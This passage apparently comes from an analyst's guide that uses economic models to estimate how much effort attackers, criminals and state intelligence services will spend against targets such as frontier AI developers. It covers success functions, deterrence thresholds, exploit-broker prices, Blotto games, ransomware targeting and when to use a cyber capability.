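Low density protects a target only if the attacker has to search for it. Suppose five companies hold a secret worth stealing and everyone in the industry knows which five, so the attacker has no large population to sort through. Even if only one of the five is viable, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attacks can attack all of them without further evidence.

An attack that most people can ignore may still be worth making against targets the attacker can recognise. Herley suggests that perhaps 1 in 100,000 computer screens would be worth an attacker getting close enough to read. An attacker who needs one success in 20 would have to identify them by features 5,000 times as common among those screens as among the rest, so *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites such spying as a low-density attack that poses little threat to the population. But an attacker targeting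 a famous company, such as a frontier AI developer, already knows which building to go to.

A famous company can't expect attackers to overlook it, so its analyst has to estimate how much effort the potential gain would justify. Neither fame nor wealth is enough to make a company a viable target, though, because the attacker still has to break in and then sell or use what they find.

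## Work out how much effort one target justifies

Once attackers recognise a valuable target, they have to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose for now that more effort always improves their odds, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An attacker who wants the largest profit keeps spending until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar on average.

Write c for the attacker's effort in dollars and p(c) for the success function, which gives the probability that an attack succeeds at each level of effort. The attacker chooses c to make

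p(c)·V − c

as large as possible, where V is the extractable value. A simple success function is

p(c) = 1 − e^(−c/k),

where k measures how hard the target is to break into. Spending k dollars gives a 63% chance of success, and every further k dollars removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. If k is $50 million, an attacker who spends $50 million succeeds 63% of the time, and one who spends $150 million succeeds 95% of the time.

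One more dollar of effort raises the expected gain by (V/k)·e^(−c/k) dollars. The attacker should stop when this equals one dollar, so the best effort is

c* = k·ln(V/k) if V is greater than k, and zero otherwise,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If V is less than k, even the first dollar brings in less than a dollar, so the attacker stays away.

With k at $50 million, a $1 billion prize justifies about $150 million of effort, and a $10 billion prize justifies about $265 million. A prize ten times as large justifies only about $115 million more because the first $150 million already gives the attacker a 95% chance of success, and further spending can't raise that by much.

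These figures assume that the attacker commits the whole budget in advance. An attacker who pays step by step and stops after succeeding will spend less on average but sometimes far more. Under this success function, the odds on the next dollar are the same after spending $150 million without success as at the start, so the attacker has no reason to give up. The average cost of attacking this way is k, or $50 million, but one attack in 20 costs more than $150 million. In practice, repeated failure would probably convince the attacker that the target is harder than it looked.

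### The 37% limit

If x stands for V/k, the best effort as a share of the value is ln(x)/x. This share is largest when x equals e, about 2.718, where it is 1/e, or about 37%. An attacker with this success function who commits a budget in advance therefore never spends more than 37% of what the prize is worth. Here are the results for a prize of $1 billion:

| Hardness k | Best effort | Chance of success | Average profit |
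|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $46 million | 99% | $944 million |
| $50 million | $150 million | 95% | $800 million |
| $200 million | $322 million | 80% | $478 million |
| $368 million | $368 million | 63% | $264 million |
| $600 million | $306 million | 40% | $94 million |
| $900 million | $95 million | 10% | $5 million |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attackers put the most effort into moderately hard targets. Easy targets need little effort, and attacks on very hard ones yield too little profit to justify much.

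In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) reach the same limit with a model adapted from Cold War research on nuclear weapons. Their attacker makes independent attempts, each with the same cost and the same chance s of success. This gives the same success function, with k equal to the cost of one attempt divided by −ln(1 − s). If an attempt costs $10,000 and works one time in ten, k is about $95,000.

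Whether the limit holds depends on the success function. It holds if no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining chance of failure than the dollar before it. It can fail badly if spending achieves little at first and a lot later.

### The level of defence that deters attack

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker gives up completely once the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−a/V), where a is the cost of an attempt. At that probability, k equals V, which is the threshold in the table. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of reaching this threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

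In one example, with each unit taken as $10,000, an attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and a successful attack gains the attacker $100,000 and costs the defender the same. At first, each attempt works 75% of the time, and the attacker does best with about 1.9 attempts on average, which give a 93% chance of a break-in. If the defender spends about $21,500, each attempt works only 24% of the time. The attacker then nearly doubles the number of attempts, to 3.7, but the chance of a break-in still falls to 63%. If the defender spends about $68,800, each attempt works 9.5% of the time and the attacks stop.

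The defender's best choice here is to pay the full $68,800, or 69% of the possible loss. Gordon and Loeb's well-known 2002 rule sets a much lower limit: under certain conditions, a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security. Their model did not include an attacker who reacts to the defence. But in another of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a defender whose system would initially let more than about 80% of attempts succeed does best to spend nothing, because deterring the attacker would cost more than the expected loss from leaving the system as it is.

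An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that better security always reduces the effort aimed at a target. To deter a profit-seeking attacker from a $1 billion target with a k of $50 million, the defender has to make the target 20 times harder. As the defender does this, the attacker's best effort rises from $150 million to $368 million before it falls to zero.

### The break-even value of a dedicated team

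A dedicated team costs a lot before it achieves anything. Suppose an attacker pays 20 specialists $300,000 a year each for two years and buys $8 million of tools. The wages come to $12 million, so the total is $20 million. If the team has a 10% chance of success, the break-even value is

$20 million ÷ 0.10 = $200 million.

A company that holds less than this in extractable value isn't worth such an attack on its own. But the attacker may be able to reuse the team and its tools. Suppose three other companies use similar software, so the same tools work on them and the team needs only six months for each. Each extra attack adds $3 million in wages. All four attacks cost $29 million, or $7.25 million each. If the chance of success is still 10%, the average break-even value falls to $72.5 million.

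Once an attacker has paid for the first attack, the break-even value of the next is even lower, at $3 million ÷ 0.10 = $30 million. A company worth $50 million to an attacker would not justify assembling this team, but a team that already exists may well attack it. This assumes that a second success is worth as much as the first, which is false if the attacker needs only one copy of something that all four companies hold.

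The break-even value shows whether a $20 million attack would pay, but not whether the attacker would stop at $20 million. If $20 million gives a 10% chance of success, k is about $190 million. For a $1 billion prize, the most profitable effort is then about $315 million, nearly 16 times the cost of the team. Few attackers could find enough suitable specialists to spend that much on, so when the formula gives a very large figure, it is more useful as a ceiling than as a forecast.

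### When effort is all or nothing

Many break-ins take several steps, and the attacker gets nothing until the last one works. Hetzel and colleagues' secret split among ten servers is an extreme case. For multi-step break-ins, the success function is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and leveling off near 100%.

An example is p(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/k)²). With k at $50 million again, spending $10 million gives only a 4% chance of success, compared with 18% under the earlier function. Spending $50 million still gives 63%, and $100 million gives 98%. The attacker gets the most success per dollar at about $56 million, which gives a 72% chance. The break-even value at that level of spending is about $78 million, and it is higher at every other level.

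An attacker therefore spends nothing on a prize worth $77 million, but about $57 million on one worth $80 million. That is 71% of the prize's value, far above the 37% limit. With the earlier function, effort would have risen smoothly from zero as the value passed $50 million.

A fixed cost has a similar effect even without an S-shaped function. Suppose the prize is worth $1 billion, and an attacker has to spend $20 million on hiring and tools before the chance of success rises above zero. The attacker gives up when k reaches about $806 million, rather than $1 billion without the fixed cost. Just below that level, the attacker would spend $174 million on top of the fixed cost for a 19% chance of success, so a small improvement in security can end an attack that would have cost $194 million.

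When effort is all or nothing, an average is misleading. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker values the target at $80 million and a 70% chance that the value is much lower, the estimate should be a 30% chance of a $57 million attack. No attacker would spend the average, $17 million. Nobody has measured the success function of a dedicated team, so it is worth trying both shapes.

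### How much security stops a thief

Schechter and Smith consider a thief who has an exploit that works on many organisations and must choose which to rob next. The thief has already paid to develop the exploit, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. The next robbery is worthwhile if the expected loot exceeds the expected punishment, unless the robbery might expose the exploit while better victims remain.

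A firm can use their formula to calculate how much security is enough in such a case. In the earlier example, the exploit was worth $100,000 to a thief with an endless supply of ordinary victims. Suppose the thief can expect $25,000 in loot and $5,000 in punishment from robbing one firm, a net gain of $20,000. If the robbery has a 10% chance of exposing the exploit, the expected loss is $10,000 and the thief goes ahead. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $30,000 and the thief robs somebody else. The firm is safe from this thief once its chance of exposing the exploit is above 20%, even if it can't stop the break-in.

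Schechter and Smith recommend detection tools that thieves can't buy, since a thief who owns a copy can practise avoiding it. They also expect thieves to avoid firms known for sharing information about attacks. They did not test either claim on computer crime records, but they cite a study of burglary in which households that seemed likely to report a crime were robbed less often.

Some thieves use one flaw to attack many organisations at once, before anyone can repair it. Each extra target adds to the risk of losing all the loot, for example because the police trace the thief and recover it. If all targets hold the same amount and each adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the thief's expected profit is highest at about 500 targets, with a 50% chance of losing everything. If each target adds 0.2 points, the best number falls to about 250 and the expected profit halves.

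For attacks by insiders and competitors, Schechter and Smith use a simpler calculation. An insider usually commits one crime against one organisation, so the defender can compare the possible loot directly with the cost of the attack. Competitors also care about only one target or a few, and have little interest in flaws they could reuse elsewhere. They may find it cheaper to look for mistakes in how the target has set up its systems. The same is true of a dedicated team that wants one company's secrets. An analyst who counts only the price of exploits in widely used software may therefore overestimate the cost of the attack.

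### What exploits and specialists cost

Brokers buy exploits for undisclosed flaws, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't repair, and sell them mainly to governments. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a security company's survey of public price lists as of early 2026, includes the 2024 list of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
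| iPhone, with no action by the owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Widely used web server software | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| Home routers | $50,000 |

The top offers have risen since 2019, when Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. But an attacker needs only the cheapest exploit that works. TrendAI argues that exploits for network equipment are underpriced for the access they give, which would explain why state-sponsored attackers favour that equipment. At these prices, $8 million of tools could include a $7 million iPhone exploit and ten exploits for network equipment, or no iPhone exploit if the team can get in without one.

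These prices are offers to researchers, and payments can be much lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, estimates that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. An attacker who buys from a broker also pays the broker's margin, so the attacker's price could be higher or lower than the offer.

One sale came to light in court. According to The Record, Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. That averages at most about $160,000 per component, while the broker was advertising up to $20 million for some exploits. This is weak evidence that advertised prices are inflated, because Williams sold components rather than complete exploits and a seller of stolen goods is in a poor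 position to bargain.

The case is better evidence of the gap between loss and extractable value. SecurityWeek puts the contractor's losses at $35 million, 27 times what Williams received. The case also fits Schechter and Smith's account of insiders, since Williams didn't have to break in. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports a severe punishment of 87 months in prison and a $1.3 million forfeiture.

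Contest prizes are another source of prices, but they are a poor guide to what attackers pay, because the makers of the products learn about the flaws and can repair them. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that participants in Pwn2Own Ireland earned $560,000 in total for exploits against Google's Pixel 10 phones. TrendAI, which runs the contest, finds that brokers offer 20 to 40 times its prizes for phone exploits, but only two to five times its prizes for home router exploits.

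Any price may soon be out of date. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports a test in which the cost of finding one critical browser flaw with a public AI model fell from $43 in July 2026 to $4 in September. Finding a flaw is only part of making an exploit. Cheaper discovery also makes exploits riskier to own. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that buyers should expect exploits to have a shorter life in software that AI models search heavily, because somebody else may find the same flaw. In the dedicated team example, an attacker who had to replace all $8 million of tools for each new target would need $110 million from the next company to break even, instead of $30 million.

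Prices for specialist labour are harder to find. The best evidence in the compilation is from i-Soon, a Chinese company that broke into computers for government clients and whose files leaked in 2024. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for access to an email inbox and $55,000 for an attack on Vietnam's Ministry of Economy. That $55,000 would pay for about two months of a specialist's time at $300,000 a year. Either i-Soon's staff earned much less than that or the ministry was easy to break into, and probably both were true. The contracts show that some targeted attacks are cheap, but they are a poor guide to what it costs to attack a well-defended company.

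The compilation also includes a leaked 2016 price list for spyware from the Israeli company NSO. Customers paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, a total of $115,000 per phone. Another hundred phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. A government that had already bought the system could therefore afford to spy on people whose surveillance would never have justified the initial purchase.

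### Which inputs change the answer most

The estimate is most sensitive to how likely a given amount of spending is to succeed. In this table, the dedicated team always costs $20 million and only its chance of success changes. The last column shows the best level of effort for a prize of $1 billion, calculated with the simple success function and no separate fixed cost.

| Chance that $20 million succeeds | Break-even value | Best effort for a $1 billion prize |
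|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | 0 |
| 2% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 5% | $400 million | $367 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $315 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $216 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $102 million |

Two experts could easily disagree about whether a team has a 2% or a 10% chance, and that difference changes the best amount of effort by a factor of more than 30. Prices matter much less. At a 10% chance, doubling the specialists' pay raises the break-even value from $200 million to $320 million, and doubling the cost of the tools raises it to $280 million. An analyst with limited time will therefore learn more from asking experienced testers what a $20 million team could achieve than from refining the price of an exploit.

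The target's value affects the best effort most when it is close to the deterrence threshold. With k at $50 million and V at $1 billion, doubling the value raises the best effort by only 23%, while doubling k raises it by 54%. If the target is worth $60 million, just above the threshold, doubling its value raises the best effort almost fivefold, from $9 million to $44 million. A rough estimate of the value is good enough for a very valuable target, but near the threshold a small difference in value can determine whether anyone attacks at all.

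Attackers also have to act on guesses of both numbers. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could gain by spreading false estimates. A company that exaggerates to investors how much its secrets are worth may attract more effort from attackers than those secrets justify, so the analyst should use the value an attacker is likely to believe.

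## Divide an attacker's effort among several targets

An attacker with a limited budget can't spend as much on every target as each would justify on its own. Suppose an attacker has $200 million and two targets, one worth $1 billion and the other $500 million. With the simple success function from the previous section and a hardness k of $50 million for both, the targets would justify spending about $150 million and $115 million respectively. That totals $265 million, which is $65 million more than the attacker has.

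### Separate prizes

If robbing one of two targets doesn't change what the other is worth, an attacker does best by dividing the budget so that the last dollar spent on each earns the same amount. Otherwise the attacker could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other.

The first dollar spent on an attack returns $20 on average from the $1 billion target and $10 from the $500 million target. The attacker therefore spends only on the larger target until its return has also fallen to $10, which happens after about $35 million. The attacker then splits any further spending evenly between the two. With a budget of $200 million, about $117 million goes to the larger target and $83 million to the smaller, and the attacks succeed 90% and 81% of the time, respectively. An attacker with only $30 million would spend all of it on the larger target.

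With the whole $200 million spent, one more dollar would bring in $1.91 at either target. This is the shadow price of the attacker's budget. If μ stands for the shadow price, the best effort against any target is

c = k·ln(V/(μk)) if V is greater than μk, and zero otherwise.

When the budget is large enough, μ is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a single target. A tight budget raises the value at which a target becomes worth attacking. A third target worth $80 million, with the same k, would justify spending about $24 million if it were the only target. But the first dollar spent on it would return only $1.60, less than the last dollar spent on the other two, so this attacker leaves it alone. An analyst can therefore summarise all of an attacker's other opportunities in one number, the return on the last dollar spent elsewhere.

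Splitting the $200 million evenly would lower the attacker's expected gain by less than 1%, so the $83 million is only a rough prediction.

### Substitutable prizes

Now suppose that two firms hold copies of the same secret and the attacker needs only one. The attacker fails only if both attacks fail. If the attacks are independent, the chance of this is

e^(−(c₁/k₁ + c₂/k₂)).

Let k be $40 million at one firm and $50 million at the other. An attacker who spends all $200 million on the weaker firm fails 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for an even split and 1.8% for spending everything on the stronger firm.

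Each dollar spent on the weaker firm removes a larger share of the remaining chance of failure, however much the attacker has already spent there. With separate prizes, the attacker moved on because likely success at one target lowered the return there and not at the other. With substitutable prizes, likely success at one firm lowers the return at both, so the attacker never has a reason to switch. The whole budget goes to the least protected firm. (An attacker who wants a profit would spend the full $200 million only if the secret were worth about $6 billion or more.)

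The estimate for either firm therefore depends heavily on the other's security. If the weaker firm raises its k from $40 million to $60 million, all $200 million of the expected attack effort shifts to the other firm.

### Why attackers may still spread their effort

Real attackers have several reasons to depart from this result. One is that they rarely know exactly how good a firm's defences are. Suppose each firm is equally likely to have a k of $40 million or $200 million, and the attacker can't tell which. Spending everything on one firm now fails 19% of the time, mostly because the attacker has picked a well-defended one. Splitting the budget evenly fails only 12% of the time.

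An attacker may also be limited in how much it can usefully spend on one firm. More intruders in the same network are easier to notice, and few specialists may know the firm's software. If the limit for the weaker firm is $120 million, the attacker spends the other $80 million on the stronger one.

The copies may also differ in value. Suppose the weaker firm's copy is slightly out of date and worth 10% less. An attacker with $20 million still spends it all on the weaker firm, but one with $200 million spends about $168 million on the stronger firm and $32 million on the weaker. With the larger budget, either attack would probably work, so the difference in value matters more than the difference in the chance of success. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), which models AI spending by attackers and defenders, likewise assumes that attackers multiply each target's value by the chance of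 a break-in and choose the target with the highest result, so a moderately vulnerable bank may attract them more than a very vulnerable firm with little to steal.

When the success function is S-shaped, so that early spending achieves little, an attacker usually does better by concentrating on one target, even if each target offers a separate prize. Suppose an attacker has $50 million and two equally valuable targets, each with the S-shaped function from the previous section and a k of $50 million. The attacker wins 0.63 prizes on average by spending everything on one target, and 0.44 by splitting the money evenly. The even split is the worst way to divide the money, even though the last dollar spent on each target adds the same expected gain.

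With S-shaped functions, which firm is weakest can also depend on the attacker's budget. If one firm has the simple success function with a k of $40 million and another has the S-shaped function with a k of $50 million, the first is easier to break into for attackers with less than $62.5 million, and the second is easier for those with more. A firm whose defences work by forcing attackers through many steps may therefore be safe from small groups but still be the best target for a large group.

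### Contest and Colonel Blotto models

So far k has been fixed, but defenders also decide where to spend. In contest models, the attacker's chance of success depends on both sides' spending. In the simplest version, that chance equals the attacker's share of the total, so an attacker who spends $100 million against a defender's $300 million succeeds 25% of the time.

The Colonel Blotto game has a harsher rule, under which whoever spends more on a target wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Two players with fixed budgets divide their money among several targets at the same time. If one player's division is predictable, the other can narrowly outspend it at some targets and ignore the rest, so both generally do best to choose their divisions at random.

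The General Lotto game is a simpler version in which each player only has to stay within budget on average. A defender with budget X who faces an attacker with a smaller budget Y can expect to keep a share 1 − Y/(2X) of the total value. If the defender has $200 million and the attacker has $100 million, that share is 75%.

The defender does much worse if the attacker needs only one success. The defender's chance of holding all n targets is the same as if the attacker had n times the budget. With five targets, a defender with $200 million in effect faces an attacker with $500 million, and the chance falls to 20%. The defender would need $1 billion to get back to 75%.

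In the solution that Paarporn and Marden describe, the defender spends the same amount on every target, while the attacker picks one at random and spends everything there. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) uses similar strategies for choosing among types of attack, and also allows the attacker to sometimes not attack. An analyst at one of the five targets should therefore expect a one in five chance that the attacker will spend about $100 million on that target, rather than a certainty that the attacker will spend $20 million.

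The Blotto rule describes a break-in crudely, because under it one extra dollar turns certain failure into certain success. It also assumes that attackers can't see the defences before they choose how to divide their effort. Its prediction that attackers will concentrate their effort is more useful than its percentages.

### Attack and defence on parallel targets

*Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) uses smoother success functions. One attacker and one defender, each with a limited budget, spend money on several targets of different value. As in the example of separate prizes, the attacker divides the budget so that the last dollar spent on each attacked target brings the same return. The defender does the same across the targets defended.

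Xu and Lui compare two formulas for the chance of a break-in. The product form multiplies the strength of the attack by the share of attacks that the defence lets through. With this formula, both sides may ignore the least valuable targets, and the defender spends more on more valuable ones. The attacker doesn't always do the same:

| Effect of each extra dollar of defence | Attacker's choice among defended targets |
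|---|---|
| Removes a shrinking share of the remaining risk | Spends more on the more valuable ones |
| Removes a constant share | Spends the same on all of them |
| Removes a growing share | Spends less on the more valuable ones |

A target worth twice as much as another may not draw more effort if its owner has defended it in proportion to its value.

The ratio form divides the strength of the attack by the combined strength of attack and defence. With this formula, both sides spend something on every target and more on the more valuable ones. In one example where both sides use their whole budgets, each divides its budget among the targets in proportion to their value. The attacker with $200 million would then spend $133 million on the $1 billion target and $67 million on the $500 million one, fairly close to the earlier $117 million and $83 million. Nobody has shown which formula fits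 real attacks better, so an analyst should distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

### When better security moves attacks elsewhere

Xu and Lui's defender protects every target, but separate firms usually protect only themselves. The earlier example of two separate prizes can show how one firm's security affects another. Suppose only the $500 million target improves its defences, while the attacker still has $200 million and the other target's k stays at $50 million.

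| Hardness k of the $500 million target | Effort against it | Effort against the $1 billion target | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $83 million | $117 million | 0 |
| $100 million | $87 million | $113 million | 0 |
| $200 million | $77 million | $123 million | 0 |
| $300 million | $65 million | $135 million | 0 |
| $500 million | 0 | $150 million | $50 million |

As the smaller target improves its security, the attacker at first shifts slightly more effort to it from its neighbour, even though the smaller target's chance of a break-in falls from 81% to 58%. Further improvements lead the attacker to shift effort to the neighbour. But spending more than $150 million on the neighbour isn't profitable, so once the smaller target deters the attack completely, $50 million has no profitable use. Of the $83 million originally aimed at the smaller target, about $32 million moves to the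 neighbour and the rest goes unspent.

How much spending moves between the targets depends on the attacker's alternatives. An attacker with enough money for both from the start would already be spending $150 million on the larger one, so no spending would move. If one prize can substitute for the other, all of it moves. A long list of other good targets also keeps total spending up, because the attacker can spend on them whatever is no longer worth spending on the first two.

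This gives firms a reason to outspend one another. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models an attacker who sees every firm's protection and strikes the least protected one. Suppose each of ten firms would lose $100 million in an attack, and complete protection costs $30 million per firm. If they all have the same incomplete protection, any firm can avoid the attack by buying slightly more than the rest, so they all end up buying complete protection. Together they spend $300 million to prevent a single $100 million loss, and the waste grows with the number of firms. This result assumes the attacker is certain to attack someone. In a more general version of the model, the waste stays below a fixed limit however many firms there are.

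*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) also finds that firms have an extra reason to overspend on security when the attacker chooses where to strike. Links between firms give them a reason to underspend, because a firm that keeps attackers out also protects the firms the damage could have spread to. In the model in *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019), firms overspend when they depend little on one another but may underspend when they share a lot of confidential information.

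### Protection that attackers can't see

Security is more likely to lower the total when attackers can't tell who has it. The best evidence comes from LoJack, a small radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars so that police can find the cars if they're stolen. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. Thieves can't see which cars have LoJack, so every car becomes riskier to steal.

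*Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack, a hidden tracking device, was available. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more LoJack was fifteen times its cost, but the owners who paid for it received less than 10% of the benefit. Collett-Schmitt argues in *Alarming Behavior* that a visible burglar alarm, by contrast, can send the burglar to the house next door.

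Schechter and Smith's formula for the value of an exploit gives a similar result for computer security. Suppose half of all firms install detection tools that raise their chance of exposing the exploit from one in ten to three in ten. If the thief can see which firms have the tools, the thief robs the others and the exploit keeps its value. If the thief can't tell, the average chance of exposure is two in ten, and the exploit is worth half as much. The effect may be weaker for computers, because attackers can sometimes probe a network to find out what protects it, while a car thief can't easily tell whether a car has LoJack.

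Shared detection has the same advantage, because an attack that one firm notices can become useless against all of them. Bono argues that firms buy too much protection for themselves and too little shared detection, since most of the benefit of sharing goes to others. Bono adds this economic argument to the formal model, which has only one defender.

### Two groups of ransomware victims

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models criminals who decide how to divide their effort between two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities, and set one ransom for everybody. The organisations decide how much to spend on backups. A victim pays only if the ransom is no higher than the value of the data it would otherwise lose, so better backups reduce what criminals can charge.

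Suppose 900 small firms would each pay a ransom of up to $50,000, and 100 large firms would each pay up to $400,000. For any given ransom, the model's criminals do best to attack only the group with more paying victims. They therefore compare demanding $50,000 from each small firm with demanding $400,000 from each large one. Infecting all the small firms would bring in $45 million and infecting all the large ones $40 million, so they choose the small firms.

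In this example, the criminals spend $2 million to develop the ransomware. The next $10 million would infect half of the chosen group, and each further $10 million would infect a smaller additional share. The table shows what happens as the two groups take turns improving their backups.

| Change | Most the small firms would pay in total | Most the large firms would pay in total | Group attacked | Spending on attacks |
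|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $40 million | Small firms | $11.2 million |
| Small firms' limit falls to $40,000 | $36 million | $40 million | Large firms | $10 million |
| Large firms' limit falls to $200,000 | $36 million | $20 million | Small firms | $9 million |
| Small firms' limit falls to $20,000 | $18 million | $20 million | Neither | 0 |

When the small firms make their first improvement, the criminals shift the whole attack to the large firms but cut their spending by only about a tenth. Real ransomware gangs have also moved toward large firms. The attacks stop once neither group would pay more than about $21 million in total, because the criminals can no longer recover the cost of developing the ransomware.

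Laszka and colleagues find the same kind of shift in their simulations. When lost data becomes more costly for one group of organisations, the other group benefits because criminals put less effort into attacking it. If backups are cheap enough, organisations make enough of them to deter attacks, even without coordinating. When backups cost somewhat more, organisations would still be better off collectively if they deterred attacks, but each saves money by backing up less, and the attacks continue.

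The criminals switch completely from one group to the other because the model assumes that effort against either group makes both equally harder to attack. If attacks on a group made only that group harder to attack, and the criminals could set a separate ransom for each, then at the starting values they would spend about $5.4 million of a $10 million effort on the small firms and $4.6 million on the large ones. The first row of the table therefore does not show that a large firm is safe.

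Backups also protect only against the loss of data. Laszka and colleagues point out that backups don't deter attackers who want to steal it. A firm whose backups make it a poor target for criminals who lock files can still be a good target for those who threaten to publish stolen data.

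## Adjust the model for a state that does not need a profit

An intelligence service doesn't usually sell what it steals. It may want to read a rival's plans, copy a technology or delay a weapons programme, and the government pays its staff whether or not an operation succeeds. The profit condition therefore can't show which targets the service will leave alone. The service is limited mainly by the number of skilled people it has.

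A leaked US budget shows this limit. According to the Daily Herald's 2013 report *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, the National Security Agency's GENIE programme secretly installed software on foreign machines to control them remotely. The programme had a budget of $652 million and 1,870 staff, but in 2011 they made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines they controlled, about 12%. The agency was already introducing software to manage millions of machines automatically, so the limit may be looser now.

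### The price of a specialist's time

To adapt the model, measure effort in staff-years instead of dollars. V now stands for the strategic value that the government places on success, and the shadow price μ for what one more staff-year would achieve in its best other use. An operation that takes h staff-years and succeeds with probability p goes ahead if

p·V > μ·h.

Suppose a service could assign 100 people for a year to steal designs from a laboratory. It values the designs at 500 points and expects a 20% chance of success, so the average gain is 100 points. The same people could instead run 50 small operations, each with a 60% chance of a success worth 3 points, for an average total of 90 points. μ is then 0.9 points per staff-year, and the service attacks the laboratory. If each small success were worth 4 points, the small operations would average 120 points in total, and the service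 would choose them even though the laboratory's value and the chance of success there were the same.

Doubling all the values would not change the decision, so the analyst doesn't have to express them in dollars. The analyst only needs to estimate how many ordinary successes the service would give up for this one, which is about 167 in the example.

The earlier formula for the best effort, now h = k·ln(V/(μk)), still works if k is also in staff-years.

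If 100 staff-years give a 20% chance of success, k is about 448 staff-years. With μ at 0.9, the best effort is about 96 staff-years for a prize worth 500 points and about 407 for one worth 1,000. A small service would stop well before 407, because moving that many people would force it to give up increasingly valuable work, which would raise μ.

Staff already on the payroll are free only if they have nothing else useful to do. But charging each operation the full market price of its tools overstates its cost. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out in a study of how to protect AI model weights that states use their attack tools many times, so one more attack costs them much less than the first. Like Schechter and Smith's thief, they still risk losing the tool.

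### When to use a capability

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model how an attacker weighs this risk. The attacker has a way into a particular target, perhaps a combination of several exploits and an insider's help, and decides each year whether to use it. The model has three main inputs:

- **Stakes (s):** what the attacker would gain by using the capability now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but only the odds of different stakes in future years.
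- **Stealth (S):** the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- **Persistence (P):** the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.

Write R for the value of having a working capability, and w for how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Using the capability now brings in s + w·S·R on average, while waiting brings in w·P·R. The attacker should therefore use it when

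s ≥ w·(P − S)·R.

Today's stakes must be at least as large as the future value the attacker risks by using the capability.

R depends in turn on how long the attacker is willing to wait. If f is the chance that the stakes reach the attacker's threshold in a given year, and G is their average size when they do, then

R = f·G ÷ (1 − w·P + f·w·(P − S)).

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. An attacker who acts only at stakes of 3 or more has an f of two-thirds and a G of 4.5, which makes R 5.77. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so it is right to act at 3 and wait at 2. Here are the results for other inputs:

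| Persistence | Stealth | Threshold | When to use the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | At stakes of 4 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | At stakes of 3 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Always |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Always |

A state can more safely hold back an exploit with high persistence or use one with high stealth. If AI models shorten the life of exploits, as d'Antoine expects, persistence will fall and states will have reason to use their exploits sooner and for smaller gains.

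Waiting helps an attacker most when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, waiting for stakes of 3 makes the capability only about 5% more valuable than using it every year. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for 8 or more, and doing so makes the capability 24% more valuable. A criminal who earns about the same from every theft has no reason to wait. A year without attacks is therefore better evidence that criminals have no way in than that states have none. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

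### Stuxnet as a test

Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev judge that it had low persistence, because it relied on four undisclosed flaws, and fairly good stealth, because it went undetected for 17 months. They judge the stakes to have been very high, since delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build nuclear weapons. With these inputs, the attackers should have used the worm as soon as possible, and they apparently did.

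However, the low persistence is doubtful. Axelrod and Iliev cite data on browser flaws in which other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% over three years. At that rate, there was an 81% to 89% chance that all four of Stuxnet's flaws would stay undiscovered for three years, which implies a persistence of at least 0.93 per year. The true persistence may have been lower, since Stuxnet's flaws were in other software and Iran could have changed its equipment.

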